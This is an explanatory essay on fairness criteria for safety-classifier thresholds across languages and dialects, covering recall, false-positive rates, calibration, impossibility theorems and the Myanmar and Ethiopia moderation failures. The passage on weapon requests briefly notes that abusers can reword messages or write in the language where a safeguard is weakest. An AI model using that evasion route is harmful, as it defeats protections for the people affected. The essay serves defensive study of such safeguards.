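# Fairness criteria for setting safety thresholds across languages and dialects

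## How a safeguard decides what to block, and what changes with the language

Companies that run chatbots, forums and social networks receive far more text than people could read, so they leave much of the screening to safeguards. These are automated checks that block, flag or escalate a message, or an AI system's answer, when it looks harmful. A typical safeguard gives each text a score and acts when the score reaches a set value, called the threshold. One safeguard often serves many languages and works better in some than in others. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also determines how the mistakes are distributed between Tamil and English speakers, or between people who write Hindi in Latin letters and those who write it in Devanagari. Fairness criteria for safety thresholds are rules about what should be equal across these communities, and several plausible criteria conflict with one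 another.

Safeguards come in two main kinds. Moderation classifiers score a text for one or more types of harm. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built to score comments for toxicity. It shuts down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Guard models are language models trained to screen both what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most guard models judge text against a fixed list of risk categories, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the multilingual PolyGuard. A few newer ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, check text against a written policy supplied with it.

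### From text to action

Suppose someone posts a comment under a newspaper article. The newspaper is the operator (the business that deploys the safeguard to its own users), and its software sends the comment to a safeguard built by another organisation, the developer. The safeguard returns a number for each category of harm. OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* gives the example of a single frame from a war film. The model returns 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and it flags the frame only for violence.

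The newspaper's software compares the number with a threshold to decide what happens to the comment. Besides deletion, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, list age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels and exclusion from recommendations. They also describe three levels of human involvement. A human moderator can make each decision with the score as a guide, the software can decide the clear cases and pass on only those near the threshold, or a small site without enough staff can let the software delete comments automatically based on the threshold. Jigsaw discourages full automation, and OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

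The meaning of a score of 0.7 depends on the model that produced it. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration after an upgrade.

### Counting the errors

Take 100,000 messages in one language, of which 1% are harmful. (The numbers are invented, and generous to the safeguard.) At its current threshold the safeguard produces these counts:

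| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful messages that the safeguard catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The remaining 10% is the miss rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 900 of 1,890, or 47.6%. More than half the flags are wrong despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

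That ratio is a matter of *prevalence*, the share of all messages that are harmful. Recall and the false-positive rate each stay within one row of the table, so on their own they do not depend on prevalence. Precision mixes the rows. With prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

All of these numbers except prevalence move when the threshold moves. Two further properties belong to the scores themselves.

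Scores are *calibrated* if they match the actual rate of harm, so that 70% of all messages scoring 0.7 are harmful. If the scores behind the table were calibrated, the 1,890 flagged messages would have an average score of 0.476, the same as the precision. Real guard models are not well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports expected calibration error, which groups cases by the model's confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and how often the model is right. Over seven test sets, the error was 9.5 percentage points for one version of Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 and 25.8 for a small model in the Granite Guardian family. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out that a badly calibrated guard can pass harmful text with high confidence, and can block harmless text because it has too little confidence that the text is safe. A model can be calibrated over all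 its traffic but miscalibrated in Swahili, so calibration has to be checked separately for each language.

*Separability* is how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones, before any threshold is set. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table only narrows AUC to a range. The 900 harmful messages that were caught all score higher than the 98,010 harmless ones that passed, so AUC is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. By similar reasoning, it is at most 0.999.

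### What changes with the language

When the same safeguard is used in another language, three things can differ: where the scores sit on the scale, how well they separate harmful from harmless speech, and how common harm is. These differences can produce the same symptom, such as too many false flags, but they need different remedies.

If a change of language shifts a model's scores but leaves the ranking of messages intact, a new threshold fully corrects the problem. For example, if a model scores every German message 0.1 higher than its English equivalent, a German threshold 0.1 higher flags the German equivalents of those flagged in English. The shift need not be uniform. If a message that scores s in English scores g(s) in German, and g always rises with s, then a German threshold of g(t) is equivalent to an English threshold of t, and AUC is the same in both languages.

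Perspective API seems to have had a shift of this kind. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, the value Perspective recommended, a platform would have removed ten times more tweets in German than in English. Softer insults in the machine translations seem unlikely to explain the gap, because Italian tweets showed almost no such difference, and a further test that translated Italian tweets into German gave similar results. The shift was probably not clean, though, because a handful of exact values made up more than 10% of all the German scores, and no threshold can separate two messages with the same score. Nogara and colleagues did not measure separability, so it is unknown how much of the problem a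 German threshold would have fixed.

Poor separability is the worse problem. Suppose harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve of the same width. The table's 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate then imply an AUC of about 0.995. In another language, the two curves might be closer together, giving an AUC of 0.96, which is still high. Keeping 90% recall there would raise the false-positive rate to about 11%, or some 11,000 wrongful flags instead of the table's 990, while keeping the false-positive rate at 1% would lower recall to about 57%. Changing the threshold can improve one rate only by worsening the other, so restoring both requires a better model or evidence beyond the score, such as a human reader's judgment.

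Real systems tend to have both faults at once. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, and set a threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. In Tamil the same threshold gave 90%. A new Tamil threshold brought accuracy back to 95%, but the models could then accept only 60% of their Tamil answers, against 85% in English. The threshold could be moved; the lost ranking quality could not be moved back with it. (Most of the tasks were not about safety, and the ranking at issue was of right answers above wrong ones, so the figures carry over to safeguards only by analogy.)

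In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran an open toxicity classifier on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. Its typical score on harmless test messages was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Setting a separate threshold for each language could even out the errors between the two, but the classifier would still be nearly useless in both, because its AUC was 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, where 0.5 is chance. The test was hard by design, since the harmless messages shared words or topics with hateful ones and the hateful messages contained no slurs. All three authors have ties to a company that develops moderation systems, though they tested none of its products.

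Aggregate figures can hide these differences between languages from an operator. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a ranking score for each of thirteen harm categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Its only statement about languages is that accuracy improved across forty of them compared with the previous model.

The remaining factor is prevalence, which is a property of the messages rather than a fault in the model. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had native-language annotators label random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Hate speech averaged 0.7%. It made up 1.0% of German tweets and 0.3% of Indonesian ones, and 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of those from Kenya. With recall at 90%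 and a false-positive rate of 1% in both German and Indonesian, the formula above gives a precision of 47.6% in German and 21% in Indonesian. About half of the German flags would be correct but only about a fifth of the Indonesian ones, even though the safeguard performs equally well in both languages. A higher Indonesian threshold would normally raise precision but lower recall.

These prevalence figures are rough (the Kenyan sample held just 31 hateful tweets), and a chatbot's traffic may be very different from Twitter's. The performance figures in the example are also better than any Tonneau and colleagues found. The best public model did not reach 50% on both precision and recall at once for any language or country.

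### Which variety is it?

"Language" is too broad a category to describe much of what people write. A safeguard can perform poorly on African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, while performing well on other English. Many bilingual people code-switch, moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence. Others transliterate, writing a language in a script other than its usual one, as many Hindi speakers do online. The term "language variety" covers all of these.

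Script alone can make a safeguard fail. Sabadin and colleagues tested a simple word list, whose Hindi entries were in Devanagari, on Hindi written in Latin letters. Nothing matched, so the list flagged no messages, hateful or harmless. Guard models can make the opposite error and score text as more unsafe just because it is in a non-Latin script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses multilingual training data designed to remove this shortcut.

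Giving each variety its own threshold requires the system to identify which variety it is processing, and often it can't. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, tested four widely used language identifiers on Cyrillic text, including Russian and Serbian, that they had rewritten in Latin letters. The identifiers were almost perfect on the original text, but on the rewritten text three scored zero throughout, and the fourth identified only part of the Russian and Bulgarian.

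Some sentences have no single correct language label. "Je to obrovský problém" ("it is a huge problem") is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Tichý and Libovický collected 655 sentences valid in both languages. The language identifier OpenLID labelled 91% of them Czech and GlotLID 83%, while FastText tended to label them Slovak. If Czech and Slovak had separate thresholds, a Slovak speaker's short messages would often get the Czech one. A longer history of the person's writing might show which language they use, but an operator would have to keep and use that history.

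### Who bears the errors

A wrongful flag harms the speaker first. Sabadin and colleagues describe people as "silenced" when their ordinary speech resembles speech that a system classifies as harmful. A chatbot user may lose an answer they needed, while a forum user loses a say in the discussion. Other forum readers also miss the comment, which matters especially when it was a reply to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues note that wrongful moderation can push members of marginalised groups to censor themselves or leave a platform.

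When a safeguard misses abuse or a scam, the target usually reads the language it is written in, so low recall in Tamil mostly leaves Tamil speakers unprotected. When it misses a message about self-harm, the person at risk may be the writer. Other misses can harm people outside the language community. For example, someone who gets weapon instructions from a chatbot in Tamil may use them against people who speak no Tamil and have never used the chatbot.

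Reviewers bear part of the burden of both errors. In the table above, they would read 1,890 messages, 990 of them flagged by mistake and the other 900 unpleasant to read. Platforms often outsource this work, and Hartmann and colleagues cite pay as low as $1.80 an hour and severe mental health problems. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that catching more than 80% of hate speech with the best public models would require people to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English was 5.1 million in a single day.

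Each of the four main criteria for setting thresholds picks out a different quantity to hold equal across language varieties:

- Under equal recall, the safeguard catches the same share of harmful messages in every variety.
- Under equal false-positive rates, a harmless message runs the same risk of a wrongful flag whatever variety its author writes in.
- Under one standard of evidence, the safeguard acts at the same probability of harm everywhere, so that a borderline message in Swahili is as likely to be harmful as a borderline message in English.
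- Under equal user burden, wrongful interventions cost users the same in total, counting both how often they happen and how much each one takes to put right.

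## Why recall, false-positive rates and calibration cannot all be equal

Ideally, a safeguard would have the same recall and false-positive rate in every language, and a given score would correspond to the same probability of harm in all of them. Two theorems from 2016 and 2017 show that this is almost never possible when harm is more common in one language than in another.

The theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true of the same data, and the difference in reoffending rates between the groups made this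 more or less unavoidable.

### What unequal prevalence forces

Solving the earlier formula for precision, P = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F), for the false-positive rate F gives

F = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − P) / P] × R.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. The identity follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds at any threshold and for any safeguard, whether a neural network, a word list or a human moderator. For the safeguard in the earlier table of counts, it gives a false-positive rate of 1/99 × 1.1 × 0.9, or 1%.

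In *HateDay*, 1.0% of German tweets and 0.3% of Indonesian tweets are hateful. For a platform to get 90% recall and 47.6% precision in both languages, its false-positive rate must be 1% in German and 0.3% in Indonesian. A harmless German tweet is then more than three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a harmless Indonesian one, only because hateful tweets are more common in German.

The platform could instead require equal false-positive rates and equal precision. Recall must then differ by the same factor of about 3.4, so German recall cannot exceed 30% even if the safeguard catches every hateful tweet in Indonesian. Or the platform could keep recall and the false-positive rate equal, as in the earlier comparison, and accept lower precision in Indonesian. A safeguard that catches any hateful tweets can have equal recall, false-positive rates and precision across the two languages only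 if it makes no wrongful flags, because precision is then 100% in both.

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Any choice of cut-offs that made precision equal for the two groups would therefore have made the ratio of the false-positive rate to recall 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

### The same conflict for calibrated scores

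Precision depends on where the threshold sits, and calibration does not, so calibrated scores might seem to offer a way out. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that they don't. Besides calibration within each group, they asked for two kinds of balance: harmful cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should harmless cases. These conditions generalise equal recall and equal false-positive rates. (If a score can only be 0 or 1, the average score of harmful cases is the recall and the average score of harmless cases is the false-positive rate.)

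The first step of the proof is to add up the scores of 100,000 German tweets, 1,000 of which are hateful. If the scores are calibrated, a fifth of the tweets that score 0.2 are hateful, so the scores of those tweets add up to the number of hateful tweets among them. The same is true of every other score, so all the scores add up to 1,000.

Let y be the average score of the hateful tweets and x the average score of the harmless ones. Then 1,000y + 99,000x = 1,000, or x = (1 − y)/99. The same sum for Indonesian gives x = (1 − y)/332. In general,

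x = [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − y).

This is a straight line on a graph of x against y, and its slope depends only on prevalence. Every such line passes through the point where x is 0 and y is 1. Lines with different slopes meet only once, so the German and Indonesian averages can both match only at that point, where every hateful tweet scores 1 and every harmless tweet scores 0. Otherwise, at least one average must differ between the languages. For example, if hateful tweets average 0.6 in both, harmless tweets average 0.0040 in German and 0.0012 in Indonesian.

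*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) derives the same result by subtraction. Rearranging the sum gives π = x + π(y − x). If x and y are the same in both languages, subtracting one language's equation from the other's shows that the gap in prevalence equals itself times (y − x). Unless the gap is zero, y − x must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

The same conflict arises whatever the subject matter. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Either the test's risk estimates must be systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, or the average estimate for carriers or for healthy people must be higher in one sex than in the other.

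The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal prevalence. No safeguard predicts perfectly, but two languages could easily have similar prevalence, and then the theorem would not rule out roughly equal recall, false-positive rates and calibration.

### Equal prevalence is not enough

Two languages with equal prevalence lie on the same line, but they can be at different points on it. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Fairness and Calibration* that the more accurate a calibrated model is, the nearer it lies to the perfect end. A calibrated safeguard that is less accurate in one language than another will therefore have different error rates in the two, even if harm is equally common in both. This conflict comes from separability, and it is probably the more important one for languages, because models' accuracy varies so much from one language to another.

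A fuller version of the earlier bell-curve example shows how large the effect can be. In each of languages A and B, 1% of messages are harmful, and the scores of harmless messages are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful messages are also normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 3.61 in A and 2.0 in B. AUC is 0.995 in A and 0.92 in B, so the safeguard is still useful in B.

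The safeguard runs in A at a threshold of 2.326, which gives 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows the results of four rules the operator could use to set the threshold for B, each of which matches one of A's figures. The implied threshold is the probability that a message scoring exactly at the threshold is harmful.

| | Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Implied threshold |
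|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 2.33 | 90% | 1.0% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| B, equal false-positive rate | 2.33 | 37% | 1.0% | 27% | 12.5% |
| B, equal recall | 0.72 | 90% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| B, equal implied threshold | 1.94 | 52% | 2.6% | 17% | 6.2% |
| B, equal precision | 2.85 | 20% | 0.2% | 47.6% | 29% |

The arithmetic is short:

- **Equal false-positive rate.** Harmless scores have the same distribution in both languages, so the threshold stays at 2.326. That is 0.326 above the mean of B's harmful messages, and 37% of them score higher.
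- **Equal recall.** To catch 90% of harmful messages, the threshold must lie 1.28 below their mean, at 0.72. In a standard normal distribution, 23.6% of harmless messages score above that.
- **Equal implied threshold.** If harmful scores have mean m, a score of t is e^(mt − m²/2) times as likely to come from a given harmful message as from a given harmless one. In A that ratio is 6.57 at the threshold. Multiplying by the prevalence odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of 0.066, or a probability of 6.2%. In B the ratio reaches 6.57 at a score of 1.94.
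- **Equal precision.** With equal prevalence, precision depends only on recall divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio is 90 in A, and B reaches it at about 2.85.

Each rule for B matches A in one column but differs from it on the other performance measures, often by a lot. Per 100,000 messages, equal recall produces about 23,400 wrongful flags in B, against 990 in A. Equal precision cuts B's wrongful flags to about 220 but misses 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages. The equal implied threshold falls between these extremes, and is appealing because it makes the same trade between wrongful flags and missed harm in both languages.

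The table also shows that calibration does not guarantee equal precision. If an operator converts the scores into calibrated probabilities and acts at 0.062 in both languages, the implied thresholds are equal, but precision is 47.6% in A and only 17% in B. Chouldechova notes that calibrated scores can differ in precision at a given threshold. Here, precision differs because many of the flagged messages in A have a very high probability of harm, while those in B cluster nearer the threshold.

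With calibrated probabilities, both languages fall on the line x = (1 − y)/99, where x is the average probability for harmless messages and y is the average for harmful ones, but they are far apart on it. Harmful messages average 0.68 in A and 0.16 in B, and harmless ones average 0.003 in A and 0.008 in B, so speakers of B are worse off on both measures.

### Equalized odds, and what it costs

Equalized odds requires every group to have the same recall and the same false-positive rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and showed how to achieve it without retraining an existing model.

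The method uses the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose. Each group has its own curve, and a fixed threshold picks a point on it. If the groups' curves are the same, as when one language's scores are merely shifted, a separate threshold for each group is enough to achieve equalized odds (equal recall and equal false-positive rates). If the curves differ, fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the curves meet. In the example, A's curve lies above B's everywhere except at the two ends, where the safeguard flags everything or nothing.

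Hardt and colleagues get around this by randomizing some decisions. Each group has two thresholds. The safeguard always flags messages above the higher one, never flags those below the lower one, and flags those in between with a set probability. Adjusting the thresholds and the probability can give a group any combination of recall and false-positive rate beneath its own curve, but none above it. At each false-positive rate, the highest recall that all groups can share is therefore that of the group with the lowest curve.

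Suppose A has to match B at 37% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. We could lower A's threshold to 1.95, where the safeguard would catch 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 2.6% of harmless ones, and then act on a random 39% of the flags. This equalizes the odds exactly, but it raises the number of harmful messages missed in A from 100 to about 630 per 100,000. B gains nothing, which is the usual moral objection to levelling down. Since the lowest curve limits every group, a safeguard that serves forty languages would have to perform as poorly in all of them as it does in the worst.

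Pleiss and colleagues found a similar result for calibrated scores. Their method replaces the scores of a random share of cases in the better-served group with that group's prevalence. The scores stay calibrated but become less informative. To bring A's averages down to B's in the example, the safeguard would have to discard its score for 77% of A's messages. When prevalence differs between the groups, this method can equalize only one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues call their findings "unsettling" and expect most practitioners to object to withholding predictions at random.

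The loss of accuracy depends on the data. Hardt and colleagues tested several rules on 301,536 American credit scores from four racial groups. They assumed that a loan was worth making if the chance of repayment was at least 82%. Giving reliable borrowers of every race the same chance of a loan kept 92.8% of the maximum profit. Equalized odds, which also required the same chance for borrowers who would default, kept 80.2%. They explain that an equalized odds rule "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

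They see an advantage in this because a lender that cannot use its better predictions for white applicants has a reason to improve its predictions for everyone else. This holds even when the other group is small, because the lender's cost does not shrink with the group's size. The argument is weaker for safeguards because the lender loses its own profit when accuracy falls, whereas speakers of A suffer the harm that the safeguard would otherwise have caught. The developer has a strong incentive to improve only if it loses money or customers because of those misses.

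### Can calibration and equal error rates be reconciled?

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that calibration and equal error rates are compatible when they apply to different outputs. The impossibility theorems apply both requirements to the same output, either a score or a yes-or-no decision. The paper instead requires calibration in the scores and equal error rates in the decisions made by applying one known cut-off to those scores.

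The German and Indonesian tweets show how this can work. Suppose the safeguard has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both languages, and we replace its scores. Each flagged tweet's new score is the precision for its language, 0.476 in German and 0.213 in Indonesian. Every other tweet's new score is the share of hateful tweets among those that passed in its language, about 0.001 in German and 0.0003 in Indonesian. The new scores are calibrated by construction, and any cut-off between 0.001 and 0.213 gives the same decisions as before, so recall and false-positive rates stay equal across the two languages.

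Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar prove that suitable scores exist whenever some set of decisions with equal error rates meets two conditions in every group: precision is at least as high as the cut-off, and the share of harmful cases among those let through is below it. Their algorithm looks for the most accurate suitable scores. These usually keep more detail than the two values per language used here. On the COMPAS data, the algorithm removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

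They also tested a looser version on survey data about household bills, with a hypothetical lender and applicants grouped by education. Without a fairness rule, the lender would have approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The algorithm changed the approval rate to 72.7% for both groups and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Requiring calibration as well did not raise the loss beyond what equalizing the approval rates had already added.

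The claim is correct, but it is less useful to an operator than it seems. Precision remains unequal, as Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. The method also requires the system to know which language each message is in, and it usually changes some scores at random.

The scores are also designed for one cut-off. In the German and Indonesian example, an operator who raised it to 0.3 would keep flagging the same German tweets but stop flagging any Indonesian ones. The method can allow for a range of cut-offs, but its conditions are then harder to meet and the scores are less accurate.

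It also does not correct unequal separability. The decisions must have equal error rates before anyone can build calibrated scores around them, and for languages A and B that still means making decisions in A less accurate.

### Approximate equality

Most operators would not ask for exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted how many combinations of recall, false-positive rate and precision become possible when two groups may differ slightly on each. Across all the pairs of prevalence they tried, they found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were available as long as prevalence differed by less than 20 points. They conclude that fairness on several measures at once is much more achievable than people had believed.

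That is encouraging for exams or loans, but it is little evidence about rare harms. There were the most options when prevalence was near 50%, and the calculation used steps of one percentage point, starting at 1%. Hate speech averaged 0.7% in *HateDay*, which is below that range. A five-point tolerance is also large relative to a false-positive rate of 1%. If one language had that rate, another could have a rate of 6%, and its speakers would face wrongful flags at six times the rate.

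A ratio is the better measure for rare harms, and *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) compares groups by dividing one group's risk by the other's. By that measure, approximate equality is nearly as hard to reach as exact equality. Suppose the German and Indonesian scores are calibrated, and the average score for hateful tweets may differ by up to 10% between the languages, as may the average for harmless tweets. Hateful tweets would then need an average score of at least 0.96 in German and 0.87 in Indonesian. In the example with A and B, harmful messages average only 0.68 even in the better-served language.

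Results on real data also seem to depend on the ratio between the groups' base rates. Bell and colleagues tested 16 prediction tasks, looking for selections that met a five-point tolerance without losing precision. In their main results, two comparisons had no solution at any selection size. One was a Ukrainian exam where the outcome applied to 4.3% of female and 10.7% of male students, a ratio of about 2.5. The other was a German exam where it applied to 8.6% of urban and 27.0% of rural students, a ratio of about 3.1. A geography exam with closer rates, 4.2% and 6.3%, had solutions at every size. By comparison, the German and Indonesian hate speech rates differ by a factor of more than three.

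A safeguard that meets the tolerances can still treat two groups differently. Smola and Smola prove that two groups can pass any finite checklist of criteria and still differ on a criterion outside it, even if prevalence is equal. For example, a safeguard could have the same overall recall in Tamil and English but lower recall for threats in Tamil.

### Changing the prevalence or the model

The theorems assume that prevalence is fixed, but people may change their behaviour in response to a rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can then both hold, even if the groups face different costs and the evidence about them differs in quality. It is unclear how far this applies to safeguards. Some abusers might give up, but others would reword their messages to get past the filter, which would make harmful and harmless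 text harder to tell apart.

Improving the model is the more dependable remedy. If training raised the mean score of harmful messages in B from 2.0 to 3.0, B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate would rise from 37% to 75%, with no loss to anyone in A. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives a more general reason to improve accuracy. For a model that is calibrated over all its traffic, the weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and differences in average score between groups always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly harm is spread across the groups. A more accurate model therefore has less total unfairness, while an adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only turn one kind of unfairness into another.

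Opposite differences cancel out in this total. In the example with A and B, prevalence is equal, so the total is exactly zero, although the safeguard serves B far worse. Harmful messages score 0.52 lower on average in B than in A, but harmless ones score 0.005 higher, and there are 99 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones, so the two differences offset each other. Elzayn and Goldin state that the sum allows such offsets and that this does not make them acceptable. Mean squared error is also an average over all the traffic, so a developer could lower it by improving the safeguard only in A, which would widen the gap between the two languages.

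## The case for equal recall

A woman who gets a death threat in Burmese needs a platform to catch it as much as a woman who gets one in English. She didn't choose the language of the threat and can do little about it, whereas someone whose harmless post gets flagged can at least reword it and try again. The argument is that a company serving both women owes them the same chance that its safeguard will catch the threat.

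Recall is the chance that a classifier catches a harmful message. In the earlier example, giving languages A and B the same false-positive rate meant missing 10% of harmful messages in A and 63% in B, so the target of a threat was about six times as likely to get no protection in B as in A.

### Myanmar and northern Ethiopia

The two best-known examples of the harm low recall can do involve Facebook. In 2017 Myanmar's military committed atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom Facebook users had also attacked on the platform. Facebook later paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to write *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR kept editorial control and consulted about 60 people with a stake in the matter.

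BSR compared moderation errors by how many people they affect, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the harm. Incitement that stays up puts lives at risk, and removing it later cannot undo an injury. When a platform removes a harmless post, the damage is usually less severe and the platform can restore the post. Exceptions include election campaigning and warnings of imminent harm. Most of the local people consulted, though not all, worried more about security than about excessive removal, and one described "dealing with scenarios where lives are at risk."

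Achieving high recall in Burmese was partly a technical problem. Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (2018) reported that over 90% of the country's phones used Zawgyi, a non-standard encoding for Burmese text. Text in Zawgyi looks garbled on a device that uses Unicode, the international standard, and vice versa. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes the need to make sure that Zawgyi text would not cause errors in the company's hate-speech classifiers. Lowering a classifier's threshold does little to improve recall if the classifier can't process the text correctly.

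Facebook's public figures did not measure recall. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) acknowledged on the company's behalf that it had not done enough before 2018, and reported progress since. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar, 63% of which it had found itself, up from 13% at the end of 2017. These percentages exclude hate speech that nobody found. If users had posted 640,000 hateful items that quarter, recall would have been 10%, regardless of how many of the 64,000 Facebook found itself.

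In Ethiopia, Amnesty International (2023) accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of contributing to abuses against the Tigrayan community during the war of 2020 to 2022, and its secretary general recalled the company's "staggering failures in Myanmar". The full report, *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), takes its title from Abrham Meareg. Facebook posts gave the name, photograph and workplace of his father, a Tigrayan professor, and Abrham reported them repeatedly. Attackers killed his father outside his home on 3 November 2021, a few weeks after the posts began circulating. According to Amnesty International, Meta could moderate only four of Ethiopia's 85 languages. An internal Meta document from 2021 put the country at "dire" risk of violence and rated the company's capacity there at zero out of three. Meta disagreed with the report's findings but declined to say more because of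 a pending lawsuit.

Neither case isolates the effect of a threshold. Most of Ethiopia's languages probably had no threshold to adjust, and the posts about Abrham's father stayed up even after Abrham had pointed them out. Amnesty International also blames the algorithms that spread inflammatory posts. BSR warned against overestimating Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar, for which the state bore the main responsibility. However, a legal commentary, Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), called BSR's report "anodyne". The cases do show how much can depend on recall, if recall means the share of harm that software, reviewers and user reports together catch.

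It is hard to tell how much has changed. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts that its researchers judged serious enough to restrict under international law. After a month, 57% were gone. The researchers reported the other 100 posts, and Facebook accepted three of the reports. After appeals, 36% of the original posts were still up. Only about 1% of the posts openly incited violence, while three-quarters used slurs or mockery, so a safeguard tuned to explicit threats would have missed most of them.

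The 64% of posts that disappeared is an upper limit on Facebook's recall for this sample, because some users may have deleted their own. The sample is also unrepresentative, partly because the researchers immediately reported the most dangerous posts and left them out of it. Without a matching set of English posts, these figures can't establish whether English speakers are better protected.

### Equality or a floor

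When harmful content mainly hurts people who speak the language it is written in, as incitement in Burmese does, the argument for equal recall is that fairness requires protecting those people as well as speakers of other languages. They can object to weaker protection even if recall is fairly high in every language. If recall is 99% in English and 80% in Burmese, a threat in Burmese is twenty times as likely to get through.

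Lowering English recall to 80% would also close the gap, so the claim makes more sense if it is about money and staff, not thresholds alone. The complaint is then that a company can afford to protect English speakers well but has not spent what it would take to protect Burmese speakers.

Equal recall may also be too weak. In *HateDay*, 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% from Kenya are hateful. At those rates, a safeguard with 90% recall in both countries would miss 170 hateful tweets in every 100,000 tweets from India and 20 in every 100,000 from Kenya. It would need 98.8% recall in India to miss only 20 there. The danger from hate speech also varies by place, and BSR found that Facebook's staff already accepted that places at high risk of violence need more moderation resources than others.

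The argument changes when the harm could fall on anyone, as with weapon instructions from a chatbot. The eventual victims have no particular interest in which language the request was in. They want as few successful requests as possible. If people with harmful aims simply use their own language, the share of requests that the safeguard catches is the average

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where Rᵢ is recall in language i and wᵢ is that language's share of all harmful requests. But some people can choose which language to use. Against someone who knows where the safeguard is weakest and can write in that language, the protection is only as good as the lowest recall, min(R₁, …, Rₙ).

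Suppose a safeguard has 99% recall in 39 languages and 60% in a fortieth, and harmful requests are spread evenly among them. Average recall is 98%, but the safeguard misses 40% of harmful requests in the fortieth language. Raising that language's recall to 90% would greatly improve protection against people who can choose which language to use, even though recall would still be unequal. For harms of this kind, the sensible requirement is a minimum recall that every language must reach.

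### Which languages do AI models protect least?

A floor is useful only if developers know which languages fall below it. The usual assumption is that these are low-resource languages, which have little training text. Two studies from 2026 suggest this is often but not always true. Both tested how chatbots respond to risky requests, not the miss rates of separate guard models.

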